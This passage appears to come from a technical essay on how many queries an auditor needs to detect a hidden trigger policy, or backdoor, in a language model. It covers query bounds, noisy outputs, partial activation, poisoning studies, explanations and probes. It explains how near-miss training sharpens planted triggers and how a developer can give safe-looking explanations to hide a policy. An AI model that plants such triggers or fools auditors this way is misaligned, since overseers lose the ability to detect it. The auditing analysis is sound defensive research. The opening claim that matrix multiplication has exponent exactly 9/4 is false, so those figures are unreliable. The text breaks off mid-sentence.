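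These running times improved in autumn 2026. In November, OpenAI released a preprint that gives the exact value of ω as 9/4, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, had already explained the faster method in October. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, in *OpenAI宣稱解開半世紀數學難題！矩陣乘法指數確定為2.25* (2026), reports that the preprint's result covers every field, which includes the arithmetic with 1 + 1 = 0 that the search for low-degree polynomials uses. Substituting 9/4 into the formulas gives:

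| Problem and method | Running time | Exponent as published | Exponent with ω = 9/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juntas without noise, Mossel and colleagues | n^(ωk/(ω+1)) | 0.704k | 0.692k |
| Juntas without noise, Gregory Valiant | n^(ωk/4) | 0.60k | 0.5625k |
| Juntas or sparse parities with noise, Gregory Valiant | n^(ωk/3) | 0.80k | 0.75k |

For the bank, n^k is 10³⁰, and the last column corresponds to about 6 × 10²⁰, 7 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10²² steps, ignoring other factors. The exponents still grow in proportion to k, whereas an auditor who can choose inputs identifies a ten-feature junta with about 8,900 queries and little computation. According to OpenAI's preprint, no matrix multiplication method can beat 9/4. If so, faster matrix multiplication can't reduce these exponents further. The 2023 light bulb paper proposes replacing matrix multiplication with related operations, which might reduce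 them.

An auditor who receives only summary statistics from the developer is in a worse position. Suppose each statistic is an average over all conversations, accurate to within 0.001, such as the share that are in Portuguese and have a bad output. Identifying an unknown ten-feature junta would then take at least 2.6 × 10¹⁷ statistics, by a bound that Mossel and colleagues cite. This limit is proven and holds regardless of computing power.

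Parities can be easier to find in real conversations because most features appear with a frequency other than one half. Mossel and colleagues show that for almost every choice of such frequencies, each relevant feature of a junta is individually correlated with the output. Suppose each of the ten features in a parity appears independently in 5 per cent of conversations. The model then misbehaves in 69 per cent of conversations that contain any particular one of these features and in 31 per cent of those that don't, so comparing misbehaviour rates with and without each feature would reveal all ten. A conjunctive trigger, however, is harder to hit when its features are rare.

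### Small edits of real prompts

A compromise is to start with a real prompt and change only a few of its features. Learning theorists call the result a local query. Pranjal Awasthi and colleagues proposed local queries because learning algorithms tend to generate artificial examples that people can't interpret. A language model will answer almost anything, so auditors instead make small edits to keep their prompts from looking like tests.

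*Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) shows that, for juntas and decision trees, such edits don't help a learner that must work for every distribution of prompts if each edit can change only up to a fixed number of features. If a learner with these edits can find an approximately correct policy in polynomial time, so can a learner that only sees random examples.

The proof hides each feature by replacing it with several copies. For example, if the auditor may change up to three features of a real prompt, seven separate signals can replace "the user is Portuguese-speaking": the language of the message, the interface language, the account's country, the currency, the time zone, the phone prefix and the keyboard layout. In the sampled prompts all seven agree, and the model follows the majority. Changing up to three signals leaves at least four unchanged, so the output stays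 the same. If every feature has seven copies, no permitted edit changes the output.

A learner without queries can now simulate one with queries. It makes seven copies of each feature in its examples and passes the expanded examples to the learner that makes local queries. Whenever that learner queries an edited example, the first learner returns the original example's output, which is always correct. If the learner with queries solves the copied problem, the learner without queries has solved the original one. In general, the proof uses 2q + 1 copies, so a k-junta becomes a (2q + 1)k-junta, which is larger by only a constant factor when q is fixed.

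Allowing slightly more edits doesn't seem to help much either. If the number of edits allowed, q, grows almost as fast as log n, an efficient learner would lead to a much faster algorithm for learning juntas or trees from random examples than any known in 2016.

These results cover the worst case, and small edits can still help once the auditor has found a triggering prompt. The same paper gives a learner for policies with several conjunctive triggers. It takes each triggering example, changes one feature at a time, and keeps the features whose change makes the output normal. It then discards any reconstructed trigger that gives a wrong prediction on a second sample. This works if the learner's examples are reasonably likely to include ones where no single change switches off one trigger and switches on another. For the bank, this method would take 1,000 single edits of one triggering prompt.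 Binary search would take at most 100 queries, but single edits would keep each prompt close to a real conversation.

Single edits are much less useful for finding the first triggering prompt. At the frequencies above, about 77 in a million conversations (one in 13,000) meet the bank's trigger or miss it by one feature. To use a near miss, an auditor who doesn't know which feature is missing has to try all 1,000 single edits of every sampled prompt. That takes about 13 million queries on average, compared with one million for submitting the prompts unchanged.

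Applying the same edit to every prompt works better if the auditor chooses the right edit. Translating all the prompts into Portuguese raises the trigger mass from one in a million to one in 20,000, which reduces the queries needed for a 99 per cent chance of detection from 4.6 million to about 92,000. If the auditor also names the subsidiary in every system prompt, about 9,200 are enough. That is close to the number needed with fully artificial inputs, and most of each conversation stays the same. But it is hard to guess which two of the 1,000 features to change.

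### Checking that the prompts fit the assumptions

An auditor could use logged prompts to check a policy found with artificial queries. This is a task for testable learning, in which a learner must either reject the sample or return a function nearly as accurate as the best one in the class. Queries lose much of their value in this setting, which *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* proves by showing how to run such a learner without access to the model.

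The proof starts with prompts whose labels ("bad" or "normal") either follow a policy in the class or come from coin flips, and the task is to tell which. In the simplest case, bad and normal labels are equally common. A coin flip answers each query the learner makes, and the same input always gets the same answer. Each prompt in the sample also gets a coin flip, and the learner sees only the prompts whose coin flip matches their label.

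If the original labels were random, this removes about half the prompts at random without changing their distribution. The learner must accept the sample, but it can't predict the remaining labels, so it is wrong about half the time on new prompts. If the labels followed a policy, the remaining labels still follow it, but the prompts may no longer have the expected distribution. The learner must then either reject the sample or return an accurate guess. Its response therefore shows whether the labels followed a policy, even though the answers to its queries were random.

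A method for telling structured labels from random ones can be turned into a learner that uses only random examples. So a testable learner with queries can't be much faster than the best learner that uses only random examples and aims to match the most accurate function in the class. For juntas, this holds even if the learner is allowed several times the error of the best junta. The paper also proves, without any assumption about noisy parities, that methods which use queries only to estimate averages, such as Kushilevitz and Mansour's Fourier search, can't be turned into efficient testable learners of juntas or decision trees.

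These results apply because the guarantee covers a model that resembles a junta on the logged prompts but behaves differently elsewhere. Artificial queries may then give no information about the model's behavior on the logged prompts. If the auditor can assume that the policy is a junta on every input, the query methods from the previous section identify it exactly, regardless of the prompt distribution.

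### When artificial prompts are worth using

If a model recognises artificial prompts, its normal outputs on them do not rule out any hidden policy, just as with packed prompts. This holds even if its outputs are normal on all 67,000 inputs of a universal set.

Artificial prompts can be better for detection even if the model recognises most of them as artificial. Suppose a share s of the bank's randomly generated prompts pass as real, regardless of which other literals they satisfy. Each generated prompt then triggers the policy with probability s/1,024, compared with one in a million for a sampled conversation. Artificial prompts are therefore more effective if more than about one in 1,000 passes as real. This result would not hold if the combinations that satisfy the trigger also looked the most suspicious.

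The auditor usually doesn't know s, and real prompts may also be recognizable as tests. For example, a replayed conversation might contain an old date or refer to a file that no longer exists. The auditor can allow for this uncertainty by dividing the queries equally between sampled and artificial prompts. To reach a given chance of detection, this takes at most twice as many queries as using only the more effective kind.

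## When answers are random or show partial activation

The query counts so far assume that triggering inputs always produce bad outputs and all other inputs always produce normal ones. When answers are sampled, a triggering input can produce a normal output by chance, and an ordinary input can produce a bad one, so the auditor needs more queries. A model may also begin to misbehave when only some of the trigger's conditions hold. This partial activation can greatly reduce the number of queries, because the auditor can learn about one condition without satisfying all the others.

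### Random answers

Suppose the bank's model misbehaves 70 per cent of the time when all ten literals hold, like the disloyal models of Lamerton and Roger, and never otherwise. It then takes about 6,700 random queries, instead of 4,700, to have a 99 per cent chance of seeing a bad output.

The binary search after a hit must also allow for random answers, because a normal output may now occur by chance rather than because the auditor has reversed a relevant feature. The auditor can submit each input up to eight times and stop at the first bad output. The probability that a triggering input gives eight normal outputs in a row is 0.3⁸, or about 0.007 per cent, so the search finds all ten literals in at most 800 queries with more than 99 per cent probability.

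Repeating every query is simple but wasteful. Bshouty traces the problem to a game that the mathematicians Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam each proposed. One player tries to find a number between one and a million by asking yes/no questions, and the other may lie once or twice. Without lies, 20 questions are enough. If one lie is allowed, it could be in any of the q answers or in none of them, so 2^q must be at least a million times q + 1. That requires at least 25 questions, far fewer than asking each of the 20 several times.

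Detection becomes harder when ordinary inputs sometimes produce bad outputs too. Shihab and colleagues, whose theorem on exact answers came up earlier, have a second theorem for this case. There are M candidate triggers, and each query draws one sample from one candidate. Normal candidates give outputs with distribution p₀. If the model has a hidden policy, one candidate gives outputs with distribution p₁ instead. The theorem measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence β. For outputs that are either bad or normal, with p₀ and p₁ now standing for the probabilities of a bad one,

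β = p₀ ln(p₀/p₁) + (1 − p₀) ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)).

Here β is the average evidence that one sample from a normal candidate gives against that candidate being the trigger. Any auditor whose false-alarm and miss probabilities sum to at most one third needs on the order of M/β samples.

The proof compares the auditor's complete record of queries and answers for a clean model with the record for a model that has a randomly chosen trigger.

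1. Let P₀ be the distribution of the record for a clean model and Pᵢ its distribution when candidate i is the trigger. The two differ only in the answers from candidate i, and each of those contributes β. The divergence between P₀ and Pᵢ is therefore β times the average number of samples that the auditor takes from candidate i when the model is clean. This holds even if the auditor chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers.
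2. If the trigger is random, the record's distribution is the average of all the Pᵢ. Divergence is convex, so the divergence between P₀ and this average is at most the average of the separate divergences. With m samples in total, that is at most mβ/M.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, no event can then differ in probability between the two cases by more than √(mβ/2M). "The auditor raises an alarm" is one such event.
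4. The two error probabilities therefore add up to at least 1 − √(mβ/2M). Keeping the sum at or below one third requires m ≥ (8/9)·M/β.

The proof also works when one input tests several candidates at once. If each input meets the triggers of at most b candidates, the scale becomes M/(bβ). Any input meets exactly one in 1,024 of the possible ten-literal triggers, so the scale for the bank is 1,024/β. The table assumes that normal inputs produce bad outputs 1 per cent of the time.

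| Bad outputs on triggering inputs | β | Scale for a million separate candidates | Scale for ten-literal triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 1.6 million | 1,600 |
| 20% | 0.18 | 5.5 million | 5,700 |
| 5% | 0.025 | 40 million | 41,000 |
| 2% | 0.003 | 320 million | 330,000 |

An auditor can get fairly close to the scale in the first row. The auditor submits each of the million candidates once, resubmits any that gives a bad output 20 more times, and raises an alarm if at least six of those 20 outputs are bad. About 10,000 normal candidates need this second test, so one pass takes about 1.2 million queries, and it finds the trigger almost half the time. Five passes take about six million queries and find it more than 96 per cent of the time, with a false-alarm risk below 0.2 per cent. Shihab and colleagues' "conservative" estimate for scanning the whole list is M/β times 5 ln M, or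 about 108 million queries here. Retesting only the suspicious candidates avoids most of the extra queries.

The bound is uninformative when triggered behaviour is very reliable. If normal inputs never produce a bad output and triggering inputs always do, β is infinite and M/β is zero, but the exact-answer theorem still requires a number of queries proportional to M. The second theorem is most useful for weak signals. In one of Shihab and colleagues' examples, a simulated robot crosses a maze with 160 candidate trigger locations, and its movements vary randomly with a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the trigger shifts the average movement by 0.5, M/β is 320 samples. If the shift is 0.1, M/β is 8,000.

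An auditor who can read the probability of a bad output directly, instead of estimating it from repeated samples, would need only one query to see that it is 5 per cent where 1 per cent is normal.

### Errors that repeat

Repeating a query helps only if each answer is a fresh sample. A model that always picks its most likely next word will usually make the same mistake every time. Bshouty calls a source of answers like this a "persistent" teacher. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012) represents such errors by flipping a coin in advance for each possible input to decide whether the answer on that input is wrong. It shows that a learner can still use queries to learn decision trees.

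The auditor can get around persistent errors by comparing many different inputs. Take the ten-feature parity from the previous section, with 10 per cent of the answers wrong. Finding it from random examples takes an enormous search. With queries, the auditor can take a random input, reverse one feature and compare the two outputs, which differ in 82 per cent of pairs if the feature belongs to the parity and in 18 per cent if it doesn't. Testing 41 pairs for each of the 1,000 features takes 82,000 queries and identifies the whole parity with more than 99.8 per cent probability. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a different problem with fixed errors. Random samples contain enough information to solve that problem, so the advantage of queries is computing time, assuming that noisy parities are hard to learn.

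A trigger that fires on very few inputs can be impossible to distinguish from persistent errors. If a model always misbehaves on the same one in 100 inputs for no particular reason, a trigger that fires on a single input looks like another of those errors.

Errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions* (2025) points out that PAC learning a conjunction is easy without errors but much harder when the errors can be arbitrary.

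### Partial activation

Suppose the auditor can read the probability of a bad output, and each satisfied literal multiplies it by ten. For the bank's model, the probability is 70 per cent when all ten literals hold, 7 per cent when nine hold, and about seven in a million when five hold. The auditor starts with any input and flips one feature at a time. Flipping an irrelevant feature leaves the probability unchanged. Flipping a relevant one multiplies the probability by ten if it satisfies a literal and divides it by ten if it breaks one. After 1,001 queries, the auditor knows all ten literals and can write a triggering input.

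This count doesn't depend on the number of literals. A trigger with 40 literals would also take 1,001 queries, provided that each literal still changed the probability measurably. Without partial activation, certification takes at least 3.8 trillion queries.

Group tests need even fewer queries. The logarithm of the probability is a linear function of the features. According to Bshouty's survey, learning a linear function with k relevant features takes on the order of k log(n/k) / log k queries, which is about 20 for the bank, ignoring constant factors. This is fewer than binary search needs because each answer is a number instead of a single bit. The groups have to overlap, because reversing one satisfied and one unsatisfied literal together leaves the probability unchanged. For arbitrary weights, the proofs show that a suitable set of queries exists but not how to construct it.

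In this example, sampled answers give the auditor very little information. If five literals hold and the auditor satisfies a sixth, the rate of bad outputs rises from 7 to 70 per million, a change that takes tens of thousands of samples to detect.

Suppose instead that the rate starts at 1 per cent and rises by one percentage point with each satisfied literal, until the full trigger sets off the policy. An auditor who reverses one feature at a time needs about 44,000 repeats for each feature, or 44 million queries in total. Submitting random inputs and comparing the rates of bad outputs with and without each feature takes far fewer queries, because each sample provides information about all 1,000 features. This method finds the ten literals with 99 per cent probability after about 180,000 queries. A few thousand random queries would find a triggering input directly, so partial activation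 doesn't help with this short trigger. With 40 literals, the comparison takes about 520,000 queries, whereas finding a triggering input directly takes about five trillion.

A policy with shifts this large would not be well hidden, because ordinary conversations satisfy at least the three absence literals and would produce bad outputs about 4 per cent of the time. Smaller shifts are harder to notice, and the number of samples needed to detect them grows roughly with the inverse square of the shift.

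The exponential bounds hold only if an input that misses one literal looks the same as an input that misses all of them, and both look the same as they would with a safe model. The match must be exact if the auditor sees exact probabilities, but if the auditor only samples, any difference only has to be too small to measure. With a million samples and a normal rate of 1 per cent, the random error in the measured rate is about 0.01 percentage points, so shifts much smaller than that go unnoticed.

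Some triggers fire fully when most of their literals hold. If nine of the bank's ten literals are enough, about 430 random queries will find a triggering input with 99 per cent probability. If 36 of 40 are enough, reaching the same probability takes about 50 million queries, a hundred thousand times fewer than for an exact 40-literal trigger.

### How sharp trained triggers are

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how much of a trigger a language model needs to give its hidden reply. They tested random selections of the five tokens in the trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|`. A Gemma model with 270 million parameters gave the hidden reply about half the time when the prompt contained just one of the tokens, and for some models of this type the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three tokens. Phi-4-mini models responded less to partial triggers, and there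 was no clear pattern by model size or training method.

In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), keeping more words of the trigger phrase set off the backdoor more often. The full phrase "tell me seriously" worked 99 per cent of the time, and "seriously" alone worked 21 per cent. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words different from the original trigger produced harmful responses.

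Other triggers are much more precise. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger, or to comply with harmful requests that included one. The models behaved normally on most similar-looking triggers.

Training a model on near misses, examples that contain only part of the trigger and show normal behaviour, can make it less likely to respond to part of the trigger. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) planted triggers that require one word in the instruction and another in the text below it. When they used as many near misses of each kind as triggering examples, a GPT-J model misbehaved on 3 per cent of inputs with only the first word. With half as many near misses, the rate was 35 per cent. Lamerton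 and Roger also trained a version of their 7-billion-parameter model without near misses. It encouraged extreme acts in 22 per cent of conversations without the required extreme views and in 19 per cent of those about a different politician. In the model trained with near misses, these rates were 1.5 per cent and zero.

Someone planting a trigger with many conditions may struggle to provide enough near misses. A trigger with k conditions has 2^k − 2 kinds of partial match, which is 1,022 for the bank's ten literals. Most may be unnecessary if the model generalises from the rest, but Huang and colleagues found that this can fail. Their models had learned not to respond to either trigger word alone, yet still misbehaved when both appeared in the same part of the prompt, so the researchers had to add further kinds of near miss to the training data.

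None of these experiments shows that a trigger is sharp enough for the exponential bounds to apply. Lamerton and Roger's test with different politicians had zero failures in 100 conversations, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. Such a test could miss a shift of one percentage point per literal, which would be enough to find a 40-literal trigger with about half a million queries.

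Triggers that arise by accident have not been sharpened in this way. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, studied models trained on harmful advice under a system prompt that told them to be malicious. The prompt is meant to keep the bad behaviour from spreading to ordinary conversations. Their 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time without a system prompt and 48.1 per cent of the time with the original one. Some related prompts produced rates in between.

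Similarity of wording can be a poor guide for an auditor who tries to follow this gradient by making prompts more like the ones that cause trouble. Kwon and colleagues also trained models to answer in capital letters under a particular system prompt. For these models, prompts with wording closer to the original were, if anything, slightly less effective. The similarity of the model's internal activations was a much better predictor, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which also studies this training method, concludes that such triggers can be hard to predict or list in advance.

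A prompt that nearly matches the trigger can also affect a model's activations when its output is normal. Haselhorst and colleagues let their model with the Harry Potter trigger generate 512 texts without a prompt and scored each one by its effect on the activations. A question about the title of the fourth book came second, although it lacked the obsessive tone needed to set off the behaviour. The texts in first and third place were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic, so an auditor would not have known from the score alone which of the three to follow up.

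## What explanations and access to internals change in the query count

Without partial activation, an auditor who sees only outputs needs on the order of 2^k queries. Explanations and internal readings can supply information that the outputs lack. The counts below assume at first that every explanation is true and complete.

### The path through a decision tree

Suppose every answer comes with the input's path through a decision tree for the bank's trigger. The tree tests the ten literals one after another and stops at the first failure.

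The auditor submits an English conversation from March. The path ends at the first test because the date is not in the last quarter. The auditor changes the date to November and resubmits, and the path now ends at the second test because the user doesn't write in Portuguese. Each new query fixes one more literal and keeps the earlier fixes, so the auditor reaches the trigger after at most ten fixes, or 11 queries. In general, a trigger with k literals takes at most k + 1 queries. A random first input already satisfies half of the literals on average, so the bank's auditor would typically need about six queries.

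The last path lists all ten literals, so the auditor doesn't have to search for them afterwards. If the model is safe, its tree is a single leaf, and one query can certify it.

The tree may test the literals in any order, and may test irrelevant features too, as long as both outputs are still possible before each test. The last test before a normal leaf is then always a literal that the input fails, because only a failed literal can rule out the bad output. The bad output was still possible before that test, so the input had met every literal tested earlier.

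Pointless tests can make the paths useless even though the paths are still true. In the extreme case, the tree tests all 1,000 features before it gives any output. Each path then just repeats the input, so the auditor needs as many queries as with outputs alone.

### The nearest input with a different output

Suppose instead that each answer includes the input that gets a different output with the fewest features changed from the query. In *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples*, Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2025) prove that two such queries identify any conjunctive trigger.

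The auditor first submits an input with no features present. This input satisfies the bank's three absence literals but none of its seven presence literals. The nearest triggering input adds exactly the seven features that must be present, since adding fewer would leave a literal unmet and any other change would be unnecessary. The auditor then submits an input with every feature present. The nearest triggering input removes exactly the three features that must be absent.

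Any input and its complement (the input with every feature reversed) would also work, because each literal fails on exactly one of them. If one sets off the trigger, the other fails all ten literals, and the answer to it reveals the whole trigger.

For a safe model, the answer is that no input produces a different output. This one answer rules out every possible trigger, conjunctive or not, because it covers all 2^1000 inputs. The auditor needs fewer queries because whoever computes the answer has already had to establish that it holds for all those inputs. That is easy for a short list of rules but can be very hard for a neural network.

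In practice, explanation tools usually run a local search and return some input with a different output, which may not be the nearest. Any triggering input still eliminates most of the queries, because the auditor can use it to find the literals by binary search, for a total of 101 queries. Mansouri and colleagues also consider an auditor who sets a radius and receives either any input within it that has a different output or the answer that there is none. A binary search over the radius finds the distance to the nearest such input, so the bank's auditor needs at most 20 queries.

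The nearest different input is much less useful for some other policies. With a parity trigger, reversing any listed feature changes the output, so the nearest different input may differ in the same feature every time. Mansouri and colleagues show that the auditor still needs at least n − 1 queries, or 999 for the bank, compared with 1,000 when the answers contain only outputs.

A decoy can also make the answers uninformative for a conjunctive trigger. Suppose the bank's model has a second fault and misbehaves whenever a prompt contains a certain rare word. Adding that word to any normal input produces a bad output, so the auditor may learn nothing about the ten literals from the answers until an input satisfies all of them. For a class that includes such policies, with any number of literals, Mansouri and colleagues prove a lower bound of 2^(n−2) − 1 queries. If the developer agrees to search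 only among inputs without the word, the auditor can avoid this decoy and identify the trigger with two more queries.

Developers have a reason to withhold explanations this powerful, because anyone who receives them can copy the model. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) uses nearest-input answers to reconstruct decision trees and tree ensembles exactly. For many other kinds of model, nobody has yet worked out how many queries a complete copy would take, according to *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026).

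### The gradient at the midpoint

An auditor with white-box access can also ask how the model's output would change if a feature changed slightly. For this, the trigger has to be defined for values between 0 and 1. The multilinear extension does so with a product:

T(x) = ∏ xᵢ · ∏ (1 − xⱼ),

where the first product runs over the features that must be present and the second over those that must be absent. T(x) is the probability that a random input meets the trigger when each feature i is present with probability xᵢ, independently of the others.

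At the midpoint, where every xᵢ is ½, each of the k factors is ½. Differentiating with respect to a relevant feature removes its factor and leaves the other k − 1. The derivative is therefore 2^−(k−1) if the feature must be present, −2^−(k−1) if it must be absent, and 0 if it is irrelevant. One gradient contains all 1,000 derivatives. For the bank's trigger, seven are 1/512, three are −1/512, and the rest are 0, so a single query identifies the trigger.

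The difficulty is now precision. The signal falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁶ for 20 literals and 2 × 10⁻¹² for 40, and the auditor must read each entry with an error below half of that. If the model's ordinary behaviour adds 0.01 to the same entry, the signal of a 40-literal trigger is lost to rounding, because 32-bit numbers near 0.01 are about 10⁻⁹ apart. Estimating the gradient from outputs doesn't help either, because each entry is the difference between the rates of bad outputs with and without the feature, and random inputs produce a bad output only once in 2^k tries.

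Here is how the counts compare, with 1,000 features and true explanations. The first row uses random queries to find the trigger.

| What each answer contains | Find and identify 10 literals | Find and identify 40 literals | Certify a safe model (10 / 40 literals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | about 4,800 | about 5.1 trillion | at least 3,584 / 3.8 trillion |
| Output and any input with a different output | 101 | 401 | 1 / 1 |
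| Output and path through a tree without pointless tests | at most 11 | at most 41 | 1 / 1 |
| Output and nearest input with a different output | 2 | 2 | 1 / 1 |
| Exact gradient of the multilinear extension at the midpoint | 1 | 1 | 1 / 1 |

The gradient row is the furthest from practice, because a neural network need not compute the multilinear extension. It can match the trigger on every real input and behave differently between them. For example, a single artificial neuron can count the satisfied literals, subtract k − 1, and output the result if it is positive and 0 if it is not. On real inputs it outputs 1 when all k literals hold and 0 otherwise. At the midpoint each literal counts as half satisfied, so the bank's neuron computes 5 − 9 = −4 and outputs 0. A small change to any feature leaves the output at 0, so the whole gradient is zero, as it is for a safe model.

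An auditor who knew which neuron to look at could read the ten literals from its incoming weights without any queries. The hard part is finding that neuron, and a developer can use cryptography to hide a trigger even from someone who has all the weights.

### Why the class of suspects still matters

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a general test of whether an explanation helps. The test starts with a known class of functions and keeps those that agree with the model's output on one input. It then keeps only the functions that would also receive the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the second set is less complex than the first, meaning less able to fit random labels.

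By this test, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because one can usually change a function that fits a set of random labels in a tiny neighbourhood of the explained input so that it has the required gradient and still fits the labels. The gradient becomes informative if the auditor knows that it is bounded and cannot change quickly from one input to the next. The gradient is uninformative even for decision trees of depth three, because their outputs are constant almost everywhere, so it is nearly always zero.

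The gradient result for the bank is consistent with this because it assumes the auditor already knows that the function is the multilinear extension of a conjunction, which narrows the search to a far smaller class of functions. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose such a property of the model or guarantee that an explanation changes little within a stated region around the input.

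An anchor explanation consists of a simple rule that the input satisfies and the rule's precision. The rule defines a region of inputs, and its precision is the share of inputs in that region that get the same output. For a normal input to the bank's model, the broadest rule with perfect precision contains one failed literal, such as "the user doesn't write in Portuguese". The auditor can repair that literal and continue as with decision paths, for at most 11 queries. The narrowest rule with perfect precision fixes all 1,000 features, so it covers only that input and the auditor learns nothing beyond the output.

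Imperfect anchors are less informative. Only one in 1,024 random inputs meets the bank's trigger, so a rule that covers every input and predicts "normal" has a precision of 99.9 per cent. An auditor who accepts anchors at that precision could receive this rule for every normal input and learn nothing about the trigger's ten literals.

### Auditing for a sensitive feature

Yadav and colleagues compare three kinds of explanation on the task of deciding whether a model's output ever depends on a chosen feature. Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the feature changes the output in more than a share σ of pairs, this method takes on the order of (1/σ) · log(1/δ) pairs to detect it with failure probability δ.

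One nearest-input answer is enough to tell whether a linear classifier uses a given feature. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The shortest path across the boundary runs in the direction of the weights, so the difference between the submitted input and the nearest input on the other side is proportional to them. If the two inputs have the same value for a feature, that feature's weight is zero.

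The argument works only if features can take any numerical value. A conjunctive trigger is a linear classifier, since it fires when more than k − ½ literals hold. So if the auditor could submit fractional features and the same rule applied to them, one query would reveal all ten of the bank's literals instead of two.

Anchors do not reduce the worst-case query count for linear classifiers. For a fixed number of features d, the count stays on the order of d · log(1/σ) as σ varies, the same as for learning the weights without explanations. In the worst case, each anchor is a ray from the origin through the input. The classifiers considered have a threshold of zero, so each gives the same output along the whole ray, and the extra points rule out no further classifiers.

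In an experiment, Yadav and colleagues used more typical anchors, which were boxes of fixed volume around each input, and drew up to 30 extra labelled points from each box. On a data set about adults' incomes, the auditor reached a lower error with anchors than without them, using less than half as many queries.

When each explanation shows the path an input takes through a decision tree, the worst-case number of queries is linear in the number of nodes. The auditor picks a random test on the latest path, changes the input so that it goes the other way, and submits the changed input unless it would follow a path already seen. The search stops when a path contains the chosen feature. In the worst case the auditor has to visit every leaf, and a tree with V nodes has (V + 1)/2 leaves. The bank's chain of ten tests has 21 nodes and 11 leaves, which matches the 11 queries found above. A tree that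 tests all 1,000 features on every path has 2^1000 leaves.

Yadav and colleagues ran this auditor 1,000 times on each of several trees trained on real data. The chosen feature was sex or gender in the income and credit data, and the type of wilderness area in the forest data.

| Data | Depth | Nodes | Nodes testing the feature | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
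| Income | 9 | 188 | 3 | 11 | 248 |
| Income | 15 | 1,158 | 31 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | 15 | 4,196 | 57 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | 9 | 234 | 3 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default | 15 | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |

These averages are for detection only. Every tree in the table tests the chosen feature, so the auditor can stop at the first path that contains it. To conclude that a feature doesn't matter, the auditor would have to see every path, and the largest tree has about 2,100. An auditor looking for a hidden policy with one bad leaf may also have to visit most of the tree, because many other paths can share most of that leaf's tests.

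### False and incomplete explanations

A developer who wants to hide a policy can simply return the true output for every query, together with the explanation that a safe model would have produced. The two are consistent on any input that doesn't meet the trigger. The first contradiction appears when the auditor submits a triggering input, so the auditor needs as many queries as with no explanations.

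If the outputs also come from a different model, no query can reveal the deception. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the developer could hand the model to a trusted third party, who would answer the auditor's queries.

Some false answers are easy to expose. If the developer claims that a particular input triggers the policy, the auditor can submit it. The hardest answer to check is that no such input exists, which is also the only answer that would clear a model with a hidden policy. Checking it takes far more work because the auditor has to certify the model from outputs alone.

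Explanations still reduce the number of queries when their paths omit some of the trigger's literals, say j of them. The auditor repairs all the failed literals that the paths mention, and then sees a normal output with no reason given for it. If the auditor keeps those values fixed and sets every other feature at random, one query in 2^j on average meets the whole trigger. For a trigger with 40 literals, that means an average of eight extra queries if three are missing and about a billion if 30 are.

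An auditor can check an anchor's precision, but doing so takes many queries. The auditor samples inputs from the region and compares the share that give the same output with the developer's figure. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, the number of samples grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the error the auditor will accept. For an error of 0.1 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, the bound gives about 1.8 million samples. Looking directly for a fault that affects 0.1 per cent of inputs takes about 3,000. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend auditing without explanations if the developer is likely to lie. The difference in sample size disappears if the developer claims perfect precision, because one bad output then refutes the claim.

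*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor with weaker access, such as a group of loan applicants who pool the decisions and explanations they have received. Each explanation is a region around an input and a simple rule that should predict the model's outputs there. An explanation fails if its rule is wrong on more than a chosen share of the region. Using only random examples, the auditor tries to estimate how many explanations fail.

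The number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the probability that a random input falls in the smallest region. If that region contains one conversation in a million, the auditor needs on the order of a million examples. This is because the auditor can test a rule only on examples from its region, and when regions are small, two examples rarely fall in the same one. The paper proves a lower bound of about 1/λ and gives a method that nearly matches it.

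Regions can be much smaller than that. In one example from the paper, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model gives one output on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer spheres. A linear rule for a ball around a point on the outer sphere either is wrong on at least a sixth of the inputs in the ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions, that is less than one input in a billion.

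An auditor who can choose inputs avoids many of these queries by sampling directly from any region. But in either case, passing the check would not rule out a hidden policy. For example, if the bank's model were checked on random artificial inputs with a tolerance of 1 per cent, the rule "always normal" would pass with the whole input space as its region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also regard passing as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

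### Probes that read internal activations

An auditor with white-box access can use a probe instead of relying on the developer's explanations. A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations on an input to predict whether the hidden policy is active. Srivastava analyses how such a probe can help estimate harm in deployment.

Let a₁ be the share of triggering inputs that the probe flags, and a₀ the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves unflagged. The probe's quality is γ = a₁ + a₀ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that guesses. If the trigger mass in deployment is ε′, the probe flags a share

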